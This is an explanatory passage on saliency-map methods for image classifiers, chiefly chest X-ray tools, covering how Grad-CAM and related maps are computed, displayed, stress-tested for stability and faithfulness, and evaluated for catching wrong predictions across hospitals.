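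### Grad-CAM and the class activation map

Grad-CAM avoids individual pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. The last such layer produces a set of feature maps, coarse grids that record how strongly each learned pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM gives every feature map a weight and adds the maps up:

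αₖ = (1/Z) × the sum of ∂S/∂Aₖ(u) over all cells u

Grad-CAM(u) = max(0, the sum of αₖ × Aₖ(u) over all feature maps k)

Aₖ(u) is the value of feature map k in cell u, Z is the number of cells, and S is the class score. The weight αₖ is the average effect of feature map k on the score. The result shows where the network detected patterns that raise the score. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because they probably belong to other classes.

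The grid is coarse. In one of the models that Chapagai and colleagues trained, it has 10 by 10 cells for an image of 320 by 320 pixels, so each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and blends neighbouring cells. This blending produces the soft, rounded edges of a Grad-CAM highlight, so they do not show where a lesion ends.

For some networks, the map has an exact relation to the score. Many image networks end by averaging each final feature map over all its cells and taking a weighted sum of the averages:

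S = b + the sum over k of wₖ × (1/Z) × the sum over u of Aₖ(u)

Here wₖ is the weight of feature map k for the class and b is a constant. The order of the two sums makes no difference, so we can add up the feature maps within each cell first. Call the result for cell u

M(u) = the sum over k of wₖ × Aₖ(u)

This grid is the class activation map, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced. Putting it into the formula for the score gives

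S − b = (1/Z) × the sum over u of M(u)

The average of the class activation map over all cells is the class score minus a constant. In these networks ∂S/∂Aₖ(u) is wₖ/Z in every cell, so Grad-CAM is the same map divided by Z, with negative values set to zero. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight chest X-rays, and the two calculations differed by no more than 0.00002 on maps that peaked at about 31.

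For example, if a grid has only four cells, with the values 4, 2, −1 and −1, and b is 0.2, then the average is 1 and the score is 1.2. Rearranging the values among the cells would not change the score.

A high score therefore can't occur without strong positive values somewhere in the map. When a bright patch accompanies a confident flag, the patch is the flag's own score spread over the image, though a radiologist might think it confirms the flag. Chapagai and colleagues call the map a "spatial rearrangement" of the evidence in the score, not an independent measurement. Integrated Gradients has a similar limit, because its attributions always add up to the score minus the baseline's score.

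The average contains no information about where the values lie, so the radiologist could learn something from a highlight outside the lungs that is not in the score. Experiments are needed to find out whether this helps to detect errors. The identity holds only for networks that end in this kind of average. Chapagai and colleagues' second model, a vision transformer, divides the image into patches and has no averaging step at the end, so its Grad-CAM maps do not add up to the score in this way.

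### Display choices that change the picture

Between the numbers and the screen, a developer makes several choices that can alter a map as much as a change of method.

Absolute values hide the difference between pixels that raise the score when they get brighter and pixels that lower it. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps for everyday photographs, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce opposite signs. For handwritten digits, which are always white, the sign was informative. It can also be informative in medicine. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades eye disease, they found positive attributions at the edges of lesions and negative ones in the interiors, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. Absolute values would have highlighted the whole lesion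 and hidden this pattern.

The gradient's sign also matters for averaging. If a pixel's gradient is +1 in half of SmoothGrad's noisy copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0. If the software takes absolute values first, the average is 1, and one of the least influential pixels in the averaged function becomes one of the brightest in the map.

Clipping limits the effect of the few pixels whose gradients are far larger than the rest. If one pixel has a value of 100 and all the others are below 5, a scale from 0 to 100 leaves the image almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile, so the top 1% of pixels all get the same colour. This makes the map readable, but a viewer can no longer see that one pixel's value was more than 20 times that of any other.

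The colour scale can mislead more seriously, because software often stretches each map so that its highest value is bright red. A map that peaks at 0.1 then looks as intense as one that peaks at 30, and an image with hardly any evidence of disease still has a red patch. A fixed scale for all images would keep the difference visible.

Some tools multiply the gradient map by the image, which makes the result look sharper. Smilkov and colleagues warn that this sharpness may come from the image itself, since a black-and-white edge in the image produces an edge in the result even if the gradient map has none.

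No single combination of settings works best for every method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that plain gradient methods depended on absolute values, while basic class activation methods were largely unaffected by such processing. Class activation methods tended to do better with probabilities, and methods like Integrated Gradients tended to do better with raw scores. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that a map has meaning only together with the assumptions behind it, and propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish one. A hospital could ask its supplier for the same kind of information: the method, the score it explains, the baseline or noise level, and the rules for clipping and colour. Without these details, staff can't tell whether a map that looks different after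 a software update reflects a change in the model or only in the display.

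## Testing whether a map is stable and depends on the model

A supplier can tell a hospital exactly how its software draws a map, but that does not show whether the map is right. Nobody knows which pixels a deep network used, so there is no correct map to compare it with. Evaluators instead test for properties that any good map should have. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that introduce or use such tests and sorted the tests into 41 groups, but the field still has no agreed standard.

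Looking at a few maps can't replace testing. If a map highlights the patient's shoulder, the X-ray tool may be relying on the shoulder, or the map may misrepresent what the tool relies on. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a viewer can't tell which.

### Harmless changes to the image

Stability is the natural place to start, because the test needs only the tool and some images. A hospital could take 200 X-rays, a quarter of them portable, and make several altered copies of each: one slightly brighter, one with faint noise, one saved with light compression. It would keep only the copies with the same answer and a score within, say, 0.01 of the original's. For each original and copy, it would then mark the 10% of pixels with the highest values in the map and calculate

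overlap ratio = pixels marked in both maps / pixels marked in at least one

Identical sets have a ratio of 1. Two random sets would share 10% of 10%, or 1% of the image, and together cover 10 + 10 − 1 = 19% of it, so their ratio would be 1/19, or about 0.05.

A map clearly fails if the ratio is near 0.05 or the highlight moves from one lung to the other, but there is no agreed pass mark above that. Chest X-rays are so alike that maps of two different patients might have a ratio of 0.3 just because both highlight the lungs. The hospital should measure the ratio between patients too, and expect a much higher one between copies of the same image. It should also check the worst cases, because an average of 0.7 could include one image in ten whose map changes completely.

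In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues ran tests of this kind using compression, loss of contrast and speckle noise, all of which affect medical images in practice. They covered ten map methods, eight networks and three sets of medical images. The maps were often unstable, even when the change to the image was imperceptible. No method was best in every respect under this damage, since some kept the highlight in the same region and others better preserved the values of the map's individual pixels.

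A radiologist usually cares more about which region a map highlights than about the exact pixels. If a small highlight moves by three pixels, the overlap ratio can fall sharply even though the map still highlights nearly the same place. An evaluator should therefore also compare the maps after averaging each one over small blocks of pixels.

An experiment by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, shows how much this choice matters. They took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and moved every pixel up or down at random by 8 levels, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT, fewer than 300 of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, an overlap ratio below 0.18. But the overall shape of the maps changed little, because the noise mostly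 reshuffled the ranking within small areas, so a viewer would have noticed less change than the overlap ratio suggests.

### A change in how the software stores brightness

Some maps change even when the picture and the network's answers stay the same. Suppose software stores brightness as a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an engineer subtracts 1 from every pixel, so that black becomes −1 and white becomes 0. The engineer also adjusts the constants in the network's first layer to cancel the subtraction. The network then gives the same output and has the same gradients as before for every image.

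If the software multiplies the gradient by the image, however, the map changes. For a pixel with a gradient of 2, the result goes from 0 to −2 if the pixel is black and from 2 to 0 if it is white. The map now marks the black parts of the picture as important instead of the white ones.

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) ran this test on a network that reads handwritten digits. Plain gradient maps passed, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline failed. Integrated Gradients passed with a black baseline, but only because the shift was the same for every pixel. When they shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern, the pattern appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for every baseline they tried. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it averaged.

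The two maps may both be correct, because zero means a black picture in the first encoding and a white one in the second, so each map compares the image with a different baseline. But a viewer needs to know the encoding to interpret the maps this way, and a radiologist doesn't know it. The systematic review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* also lists sensitivity to preprocessing among the weaknesses of heatmaps. A hospital can't easily run the test itself, since it involves editing the network, but it can ask the supplier for the result whenever an update changes how the software scales images.

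### Changes designed to mislead

Random noise is a milder test than changes designed to disturb the map. Ghorbani and colleagues used designed changes to move the highlight to other parts of the photograph without changing the network's label. In one example, the map of a truck came to highlight a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose what the new map should look like. They altered one photograph in each pair, almost invisibly, until its map resembled the other's. This worked for all six methods they tried, with 100 images for each. The network still put every image in the same class, and its outputs typically changed by about a thousandth. They traced the weakness to the curvature of the network's output, the same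 quantity used in the stability limit of Bhusal and colleagues.

These experiments show the worst case, and few hospitals need to worry that someone is tampering with their X-rays. The risk is greater when the person who supplies the images stands to gain from how the maps look. Repetto and colleagues warn that such tampering could make a biased model look clinically sound to an auditor.

Ghorbani and colleagues raise a deeper objection to their own result. A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one particular image, and the maps from before and after the change may both be correct. In that case the network is fragile and the method is not at fault, as with the function max(x₁, x₂), whose gradient jumps. Even so, if an invisible change to the image would have moved the highlight, the highlight does not give a radiologist a good reason to look at one part of the lung rather than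 another.

### The same tool trained twice

Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce networks with different weights but often similar accuracy. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested whether such networks produce similar maps. They used eight map methods and two public sets of chest X-rays, one for collapsed lung and one for pneumonia. They compared the maps using the structural similarity index, which measures similarity in brightness, contrast and pattern and gives 1 for identical pictures and 0 for pictures with nothing in common.

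XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but highlights whole regions instead of single pixels, was the most repeatable method. Its maps from the two networks had a similarity of 0.64 for collapsed lung and 0.84 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad was the least repeatable, at 0.18 and 0.27. It removes noise by averaging over noisy copies of an image, which does nothing about differences between two networks. When Arun and colleagues compared networks of two different designs, XRAI's similarity fell to 0.49 and 0.75.

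For comparison, they trained pairs of networks to mark the disease directly. The outputs of the paired networks had similarities of 0.98 for collapsed lung and 0.80 for pneumonia. The first figure may overstate how well the networks agree, because a collapsed lung covers a small part of the picture and two nearly blank outputs are bound to look alike.

Low repeatability means that a highlight is partly due to chance in one training run. If the supplier retrained the X-ray tool on the same images, a patient could get the same answer with a different highlight. Either map could still be right, because two networks can reach the same answer from different evidence, and Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the networks' maps need not agree.

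High stability proves even less, because a fixed drawing of two lungs laid over every X-ray would score perfectly on every test described so far. Repetto and colleagues also cite research in which a small change to a medical image reversed the network's answer while the map, which should have changed too, looked much the same.

### Erasing what the model has learned

The drawing of two lungs fails as an explanation because it has nothing to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests to catch maps of this sort. The main one works as follows:

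1. Compute maps of some images with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers and compute the maps again.
3. Do the same with the layer before it, and continue down to the first layer, until nothing the network learned is left.
4. Compare the maps from each stage with the originals.

If a network with randomized weights produces the same maps as the trained one, the maps can't show what the trained one learned. In the experiments, plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the upper layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines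 shapes without a model.

The other test trains a network on shuffled labels. The network can memorise its training images but can't learn what distinguishes the classes. On handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still produced maps that clearly showed the digit for such a network, although the positive and negative values no longer matched those from a network trained on the correct labels. Showing only absolute values would have hidden this difference.

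Arun and colleagues repeated the weight test on their chest X-ray networks. A method passed if the maps from the fully randomised network were less similar to the originals than maps of different patients usually are to each other. The table shows these results next to those from the two training runs, where passing required a similarity above 0.5.

| Method | Random weights: collapsed lung | Random weights: pneumonia | Two training runs: collapsed lung | Two training runs: pneumonia |
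|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| SmoothGrad | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| XRAI | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

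XRAI was the most repeatable method, and the only one whose highlights matched the diseased area better than an average of the outlines in the training data. Yet it failed the weight test on both diseases. Both results are probably due to how XRAI divides each picture into regions before scoring them. It uses the picture's visible structure, so the regions are the same whatever the network has learned.

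Adebayo and colleagues judged maps differently, so their results seem to contradict the table, where guided backpropagation passes and plain gradients fail once. In their study, guided backpropagation maps stayed the same while the upper layers were random, but Arun and colleagues judged maps only after randomising every layer. Arun and colleagues' pass mark also depends on the method. Speckled gradient maps of different patients may have little in common, which would make the mark hard to get under. A supplier who reports that its maps "passed the randomisation test" should therefore say which layers were random and what counted as a pass.

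### What the randomisation test can't show

Three later papers question how much the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), argue that the choice of task can by itself make a method fail the test. If every picture is a white digit on an empty background, any map that responds to the picture will highlight the digit, because there is nothing else to highlight. Maps from a trained and a random network may then look alike even if the method does depend on the model. Using simple tasks they built for this purpose, they showed that the task could explain some of the original conclusions.

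Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found that uninformative random maps easily score well on these checks. A map of pure noise, redrawn each time, never resembles the previous one, so it appears to depend strongly on the model. They also showed that patterns that are strong in the lower layers tend to keep contributing strongly to the output after the layers above are randomized. Even a faithful map should therefore change only to a certain extent, so ranking methods by how much their maps change makes no sense.

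In *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024), Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the test with two new versions. One averages over many samples to keep speckle from dominating the comparison. The other measures whether the maps become more complex once the whole network is randomized, instead of comparing the maps directly.

Despite these objections, a map that shows what a network learned must still change in some way when the learning is removed. Passing a randomisation test is therefore necessary, but far from sufficient. Suppose software drew a red circle on every X-ray and placed it higher in the picture when the tool's score was higher. The map would be stable, because a harmless change that left the score alone would not move the circle. It would also depend on the model, because random weights would change the score and move the circle. But the circle's position would not show which parts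 of the X-ray affected the score. The chest X-ray maps of Chapagai and colleagues also passed a randomisation test, which left open whether they could help anyone find errors.

### The watermark experiment

Given Yona and Greenfeld's objection, a better experiment would keep the test images identical and change only what the network has learned about one part of them. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, February 2026) reports such an experiment.

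In a well-known success from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score back through the network layer by layer, to a network that told horses from cars. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other, and so seemed to expose a shortcut the network had learned. Clark and colleagues responded by asking whether the map highlighted the watermark because the network used it or simply because watermarks stand out.

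They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 9,600 photographs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each and gave no information about the animal. In the third, no training image had a watermark. They trained 25 networks for each condition, using five starting points on each of five random divisions of the data.

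The networks in the first condition learned to use the clue. Their AUROC was 0.92 on new images with the same link between watermarks and dogs, but fell to 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. The networks in the second condition scored 0.89 on both sets.

Each network then processed every test image twice, with and without the watermark. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average importance of all pixels in the image. This ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it in all three conditions, including the two in which the watermark had never been a clue.

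To summarise the results, they used R², the share of the variation in importance that a factor explains.

| Factor | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the test image has a watermark | 45% | 64% | 63% | 67% | 54% |
| Whether the watermark was a clue in training (first two conditions) | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Which of the three conditions the network was trained in | 31% | 11% | 10% | 8% | 15% |

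The middle row matters for finding shortcuts, and it shows that whether the network had learned to use the watermark explained at most 3% of the variation. The figures in the bottom row are higher because they include the networks trained without watermarks, but the watermark was rated more important in those networks than in the others. Someone who treated a strong highlight as a sign of a shortcut would therefore have suspected the networks that could not have learned one.

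Two further experiments suggest that the maps were responding to the pixel values themselves. When Clark and colleagues stored dark pixels as high numbers and bright ones as low numbers, networks trained on these images were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP, LRP-ε and, in the first two conditions, Integrated Gradients now gave a watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. The researchers also trained networks to tell animals from vehicles, with brightness as the possible clue. Every method except deconvolution gave brightness more importance in brighter test images and less in darker ones, whatever the network had learned about brightness.

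Clark and colleagues tested only one standard type of convolutional network on everyday photographs, with the methods at their default settings. They did not test plain gradients or Grad-CAM, the two methods that did best in the original randomisation tests. All five methods they tested also gave the watermark slightly more importance when it had been a clue, so learning did have some effect.

A network may have to process a watermark in order to ignore it, much as a listener has to recognise a hum to hear the speech behind it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. So a saliency map that highlights a meaningless watermark may accurately show what the network computes. But an operator still can't tell from the map whether the network has correctly learned to ignore the watermark or is wrongly treating it as evidence of a dog.

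A highlight on a printed label is therefore a less reliable warning about the X-ray tool, since the map might mark the label just because it is bright and has sharp edges. To learn more, an engineer can cover the label and run the tool again. If the score hardly changes on many such images, the tool probably doesn't depend on the label.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

Covering the label is a small version of the deletion test, the most common test of faithfulness. Software divides the image into patches and removes them from most to least important, as ranked by the map, while recording the model's confidence. If the map is faithful, confidence should drop quickly. The score is the area under the confidence curve, and lower is better. The insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the most important patches first, so a higher score is better.

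Neither figure means much without a comparison, so the evaluator also removes patches in random order. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, report a benchmark with a test of this type, where higher scores are better. A random map scored 1.59, while two established methods, Grad-CAM++ and occlusion, scored 1.25 and 1.22. Both methods beat the random map on a measure of whether the highlights fell on the right object. Their maps looked sensible, but removing what they highlighted affected the network less than removing pixels at random.

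The main difficulty is that removing part of an image means putting something in its place. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined the consequences in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They used a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion, and ran the deletion test with four ways of removing a patch. Three overwrite the patch with extreme black, extreme white or the lowest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the network's calculations.

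| What happens to a removed patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Extreme white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Lowest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Left out of the calculation | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the test could barely distinguish any map from a random order. The patches were darker than anything in the scans and probably disrupted the network wherever they appeared. With attention masking, the same maps were clearly better than random. A supplier could therefore make a good map look useless, or hide the difference between a good map and a bad one, by its choice of filler.

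Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which follows the flow of attention through a transformer, swapped ranks depending on the filler, but the difference between their scores was smaller than the margin of error. Their maps of scans without lesions looked noticeably different even though their scores were the same. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM designed to be more faithful, did worse than Grad-CAM in every row. These results come from one network, which was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the ranking may not hold for other tools. The effect of the filler applies more generally than the ranking does.

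Attention masking is possible only in transformers. For convolutional networks, evaluators can replace the removed pixels with values estimated from the surrounding ones, which is less disruptive than making them black, though the values are still guesses.

Even with a perfect filler, the deletion test can understate an input's importance when another input can replace it. For example, if the score is max(x₁, x₂), it depends on x₁ alone at the point (1.00, 0.99). But setting x₁ to zero lowers the score only to 0.99, the value of x₂, so the test would make x₁ look unimportant. Similarly, if an X-ray shows disease in both lungs, the tool's confidence may stay high when an evaluator removes one lung from the image, even though the tool was using that lung.

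Hooker and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid strange-looking images by retraining. They removed the most important pixels from every training image as well, trained a new network on the results and measured how much accuracy it lost. Poolpol and colleagues report that several methods scored close to a random ranking on this test. But the new network may learn to use pixels that the original network, which the map describes, ignored. The test therefore measures how much information the removed pixels held, not whether the original network relied on them. It also takes a lot of computation, because every map method needs new training runs.

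Given such problems, *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) concludes that existing tests do not compare maps fairly or meaningfully. This is too harsh if the tests are used to reject bad maps. If a map does no better than a random order under several reasonable fillers, there is little reason to think it is faithful. The tests are much weaker evidence for choosing between two maps that both pass.

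### When methods disagree

An evaluator who has several methods left can compare their maps for the same image. Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods on four tasks involving tables, text and images. They measured how closely the methods agreed on the order of importance of the input features, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Sarpong and Commey report that the median was below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues also found that practitioners tend to settle such disagreements by rules of thumb, such as choosing a familiar method.

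The methods can disagree without any of them being faulty, because they measure different things. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave very different results for max(x₁, x₂), and both were correct by their own definitions. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so better engineering won't remove the conflict. The hospital has to decide what it wants to know, such as which changes would alter the score, and choose a method that measures it.

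Agreement between methods also doesn't show that their maps are right. All five methods in the watermark experiment highlighted the watermark, whether or not it was a clue. Methods that share the same gradients, or respond to the same bright edges, can make the same mistake. Showing a radiologist several maps and letting them choose is the worst policy, since they will probably prefer the one that fits what they already believe.

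### Making maps steadier

A map can be made more stable by changing how the software computes it or by changing the network. Dombrowski and colleagues changed the computation. They replaced each ReLU with a smooth curve only while computing the map, so the tool's answers stayed the same. As they made the curve gentler, the manipulated maps returned to roughly what they had been before the tampering. The method was about as robust as SmoothGrad and much faster, because it needs one pass through the network instead of 10 to 50. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could still try to defeat it, but with less success. Like SmoothGrad, however, the method describes a smoother function than the one that makes the decisions.

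Changing the network avoids this mismatch. Bhusal and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the network is trained on images with small alterations chosen to mislead it. This made the maps more stable when noise was added to the image, but less stable relative to the network's output, meaning they changed more for a given change in its scores. To counter this, Bhusal and colleagues added a step that blurs the feature maps inside the network. The table shows their results for three sets of small images, with instability measured on plain gradient maps.

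| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette (ten easy classes of photograph) | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Instability relative to output, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Instability relative to output, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
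| Instability relative to output, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Blurring undid part of the damage, but by this measure the maps were still no steadier than those from ordinary training. They were the most robust to noise in the image, and they did about as well as before, or better, on most of the deletion-type tests. However, accuracy fell. If the X-ray tool's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, it would make 1,000 more mistakes in every 10,000 images, which no improvement in the maps could justify. The loss might be smaller with gentler training or a larger network, but a hospital would have to measure it separately for each data slice.

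Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps from the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they trusted the model's classification, based on the map. The average was 2.02 for networks with ordinary training and 3.14 for those with adversarial training and blurring. The cleaner maps from the adversarially trained networks gave the students more confidence in them, even though these networks were about 10 points less accurate, which the students could not have known from the maps.

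A supplier that uses either method to make its maps more stable should then repeat the randomisation and deletion tests, because more smoothing always raises the stability score. With enough smoothing, the overlap ratio would approach 1 for every altered copy of an X-ray, but the map would be nearly the same for every patient.

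## Whether a saliency map shows that a prediction is wrong

People usually display a saliency map beside an output because it might help someone catch mistakes. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* explains that a physician could use the map to check whether a model relies on the areas a physician would examine or on irrelevant ones. By this reasoning, an output is probably wrong if the map highlights the wrong place and probably right if it highlights the right one.

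A saliency map can help show whether a prediction is wrong only if the maps of right and wrong predictions differ. Suppose an X-ray tool flags 100 images for disease, and 60 of them show it. If the map highlights a sensible place on 90% of the right flags and 85% of the wrong ones, 88 flags have sensible maps. Of those, 54 are right, or 61%, which is barely more than the 60% a radiologist would expect without a map. Of the 12 flags with odd maps, half are right. If only 20% of the wrong flags had sensible maps, a flag with a sensible map would have an 87% chance of being right, and a flag with an odd map would have a 16% chance.

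### Whether the highlight falls on the disease

Early tests compared the maps with radiologists' markings. Harvard Medical School describes a 2022 experiment in which Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues tested seven saliency map methods on chest X-rays with ten common findings. One group of radiologists outlined each finding, and a second group marked the same images for comparison. The team calculated a hit rate, the share of images on which the map's brightest point fell inside the outline. For the second group, it used the point each radiologist considered most representative.

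Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the radiologists'. For lung lesions it was 66% lower. The maps did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as expected of a method that works on a coarse grid. They did better when measured by the overlap between the whole highlighted area and the outline. On that measure, Grad-CAM scored higher than the radiologists for two of the ten findings.

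One result from this experiment counts against the first half of the assumption. The model was very good at recognising X-rays showing medical devices, with an AUROC of 0.97, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device in only 36% of those images. A radiologist who distrusted a prediction whenever the highlight was misplaced would have doubted many correct ones.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, applied five map methods to 11 networks and three sets of images. Some networks predicted well even though almost none of the attribution fell inside the area that annotators had marked. In most comparisons, the maps of larger networks matched the marked areas no better than those of smaller ones. The small size of the marked areas may be part of the reason so little attribution fell inside them. In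 the images of collapsed lungs, the marked area covered an average of 1.4% of the picture, so a map spread evenly over the image would also put almost none of its attribution there.

A prediction may be right even if a misplaced highlight correctly shows what the network used. The network may have used a shortcut that happens to work, or a sign of disease outside the outline. Saporta's team acknowledged that they could not tell whether the model or the map method was at fault for misplaced highlights. They also found that the maps tended to match the outlines better when the model was more confident. A radiologist might therefore learn little from a well-placed highlight beyond what the model's confidence score shows.

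### A test at three hospitals

Chapagai and colleagues directly tested whether saliency maps show that a prediction is wrong in a study from November 2026. They trained two models, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on chest X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health. They ran both on new images from that hospital, 720 X-rays from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi, which they treated as one site. The models checked each image for up to 12 findings, making 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models flagged were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so there were many errors on which to test the maps.

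The Grad-CAM highlights were again less accurate than radiologists. On the 520 findings from Stanford that radiologists had also located, the hit rate was 0.575 for the convolutional network, 0.381 for the transformer and 0.888 for the radiologists. Accuracy varied widely between findings. The convolutional network's highlight fell on an enlarged heart 96% of the time at the training hospital, but on thickening of the lung's lining only 5% of the time in Hanoi.

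To find out whether the maps could detect errors, the researchers needed a number that software could compute without knowing the right answer. They called it anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the chest region covers)

Software outlined the chest region around the lungs and heart on each X-ray. E is the region's share of the attribution divided by its share of the image area. If the region covers half the image and contains 80% of the attribution, E is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1, and a map that mostly highlights the shoulders or a printed label has an E below 1.

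The convolutional network's correct and incorrect flags both had a median enrichment of about 1.6 at every site, and fewer than 3% of flags had an enrichment below 1. A radiologist looking for highlights outside the chest would have found very few, even though roughly half or more of the flags were wrong. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which lies in the chest just as real disease does.

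The table compares enrichment with the margin and with a check on whether the model gave similar scores to an image and its mirror image. For each measure, it gives the chance that a random correct flag ranks above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Convolutional network** | | | |
| Margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
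| Enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Margin and mirror check | 0.646 | 0.625 | 0.669 |
| Margin, mirror check and enrichment | 0.648 | 0.616 | 0.646 |
| **Vision transformer** | | | |
| Margin | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |
| Enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Margin and mirror check | 0.661 | 0.664 | 0.676 |
| Margin, mirror check and enrichment | 0.661 | 0.668 | 0.678 |

The margin is only a modest guide to whether a flag is right, but enrichment was close to guessing in five of the six tests. Adding enrichment to the other two measures raised the result by less than 0.005 at best, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site. A class activation map rearranges the score, but enrichment depends on where the evidence lies, and among flags it was nearly unrelated to the margin. The location therefore added information that the margin lacked, but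 it was almost no help in judging whether a flag was right.

### How the relation reversed between hospitals

In Hanoi, adding enrichment made the convolutional network's error detector worse, lowering its result from 0.669 to 0.646. The detector is a formula that weights each measure, and the researchers had set the weights at the training hospital. There, among flags with similar margins and mirror checks, those with more attribution in the chest were wrong slightly more often, so enrichment got a small negative weight. In Hanoi, flags with more attribution in the chest were more often right, so the negative weight shifted the detector's scores in the wrong direction.

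Maps from two other methods, LIME and SHAP, changed in the same way, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM. LIME hides patches of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. SHAP estimates each pixel's contribution relative to a set of background images. Enrichment rose from 0.496 at the training hospital to 0.600 in Hanoi for LIME maps, and from 0.454 to 0.556 for SHAP maps.

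The most likely cause is a different mixture of findings. At the training hospital, flags for an enlarged heart had a median enrichment of 1.94, compared with 1.56 for thickening of the lung's lining. Suppose a tool flags only these two findings. At one hospital, 70% of the heart flags and 50% of the lining flags are wrong, so high enrichment is associated with errors. At another, the figures are 30% and 60%, so high enrichment is associated with correct answers. The overall relation would reverse even if enrichment couldn't distinguish right from wrong heart flags at either hospital.

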